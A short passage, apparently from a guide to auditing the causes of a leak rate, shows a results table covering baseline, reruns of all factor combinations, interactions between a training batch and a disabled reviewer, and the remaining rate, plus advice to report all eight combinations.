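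| Baseline | An ordinary message, a model trained without the batch, and a reviewer that is switched on. The leak rate is 0. |
| Test used | Full reruns of every combination of the three factors, with retraining for the batch, and the number of runs and margin of error for each. |
| Interactions checked | All pairs and the full set. The batch and the missing reviewer are redundant, and repairing both lowers the rate from 0.4 to 0.1. |
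| Remainder | None in the rebuilt system. The auditor should also give the difference from the rate in the company's logs. |

The entry recording which test was used matters most when the auditor has relied on an estimate, such as a gradient, an influence score or a language model's reading of a log, because a reader deciding on a repair needs to know whether anyone then made the change and reran the system. With only three factors, the auditor should print the rates for all eight combinations.
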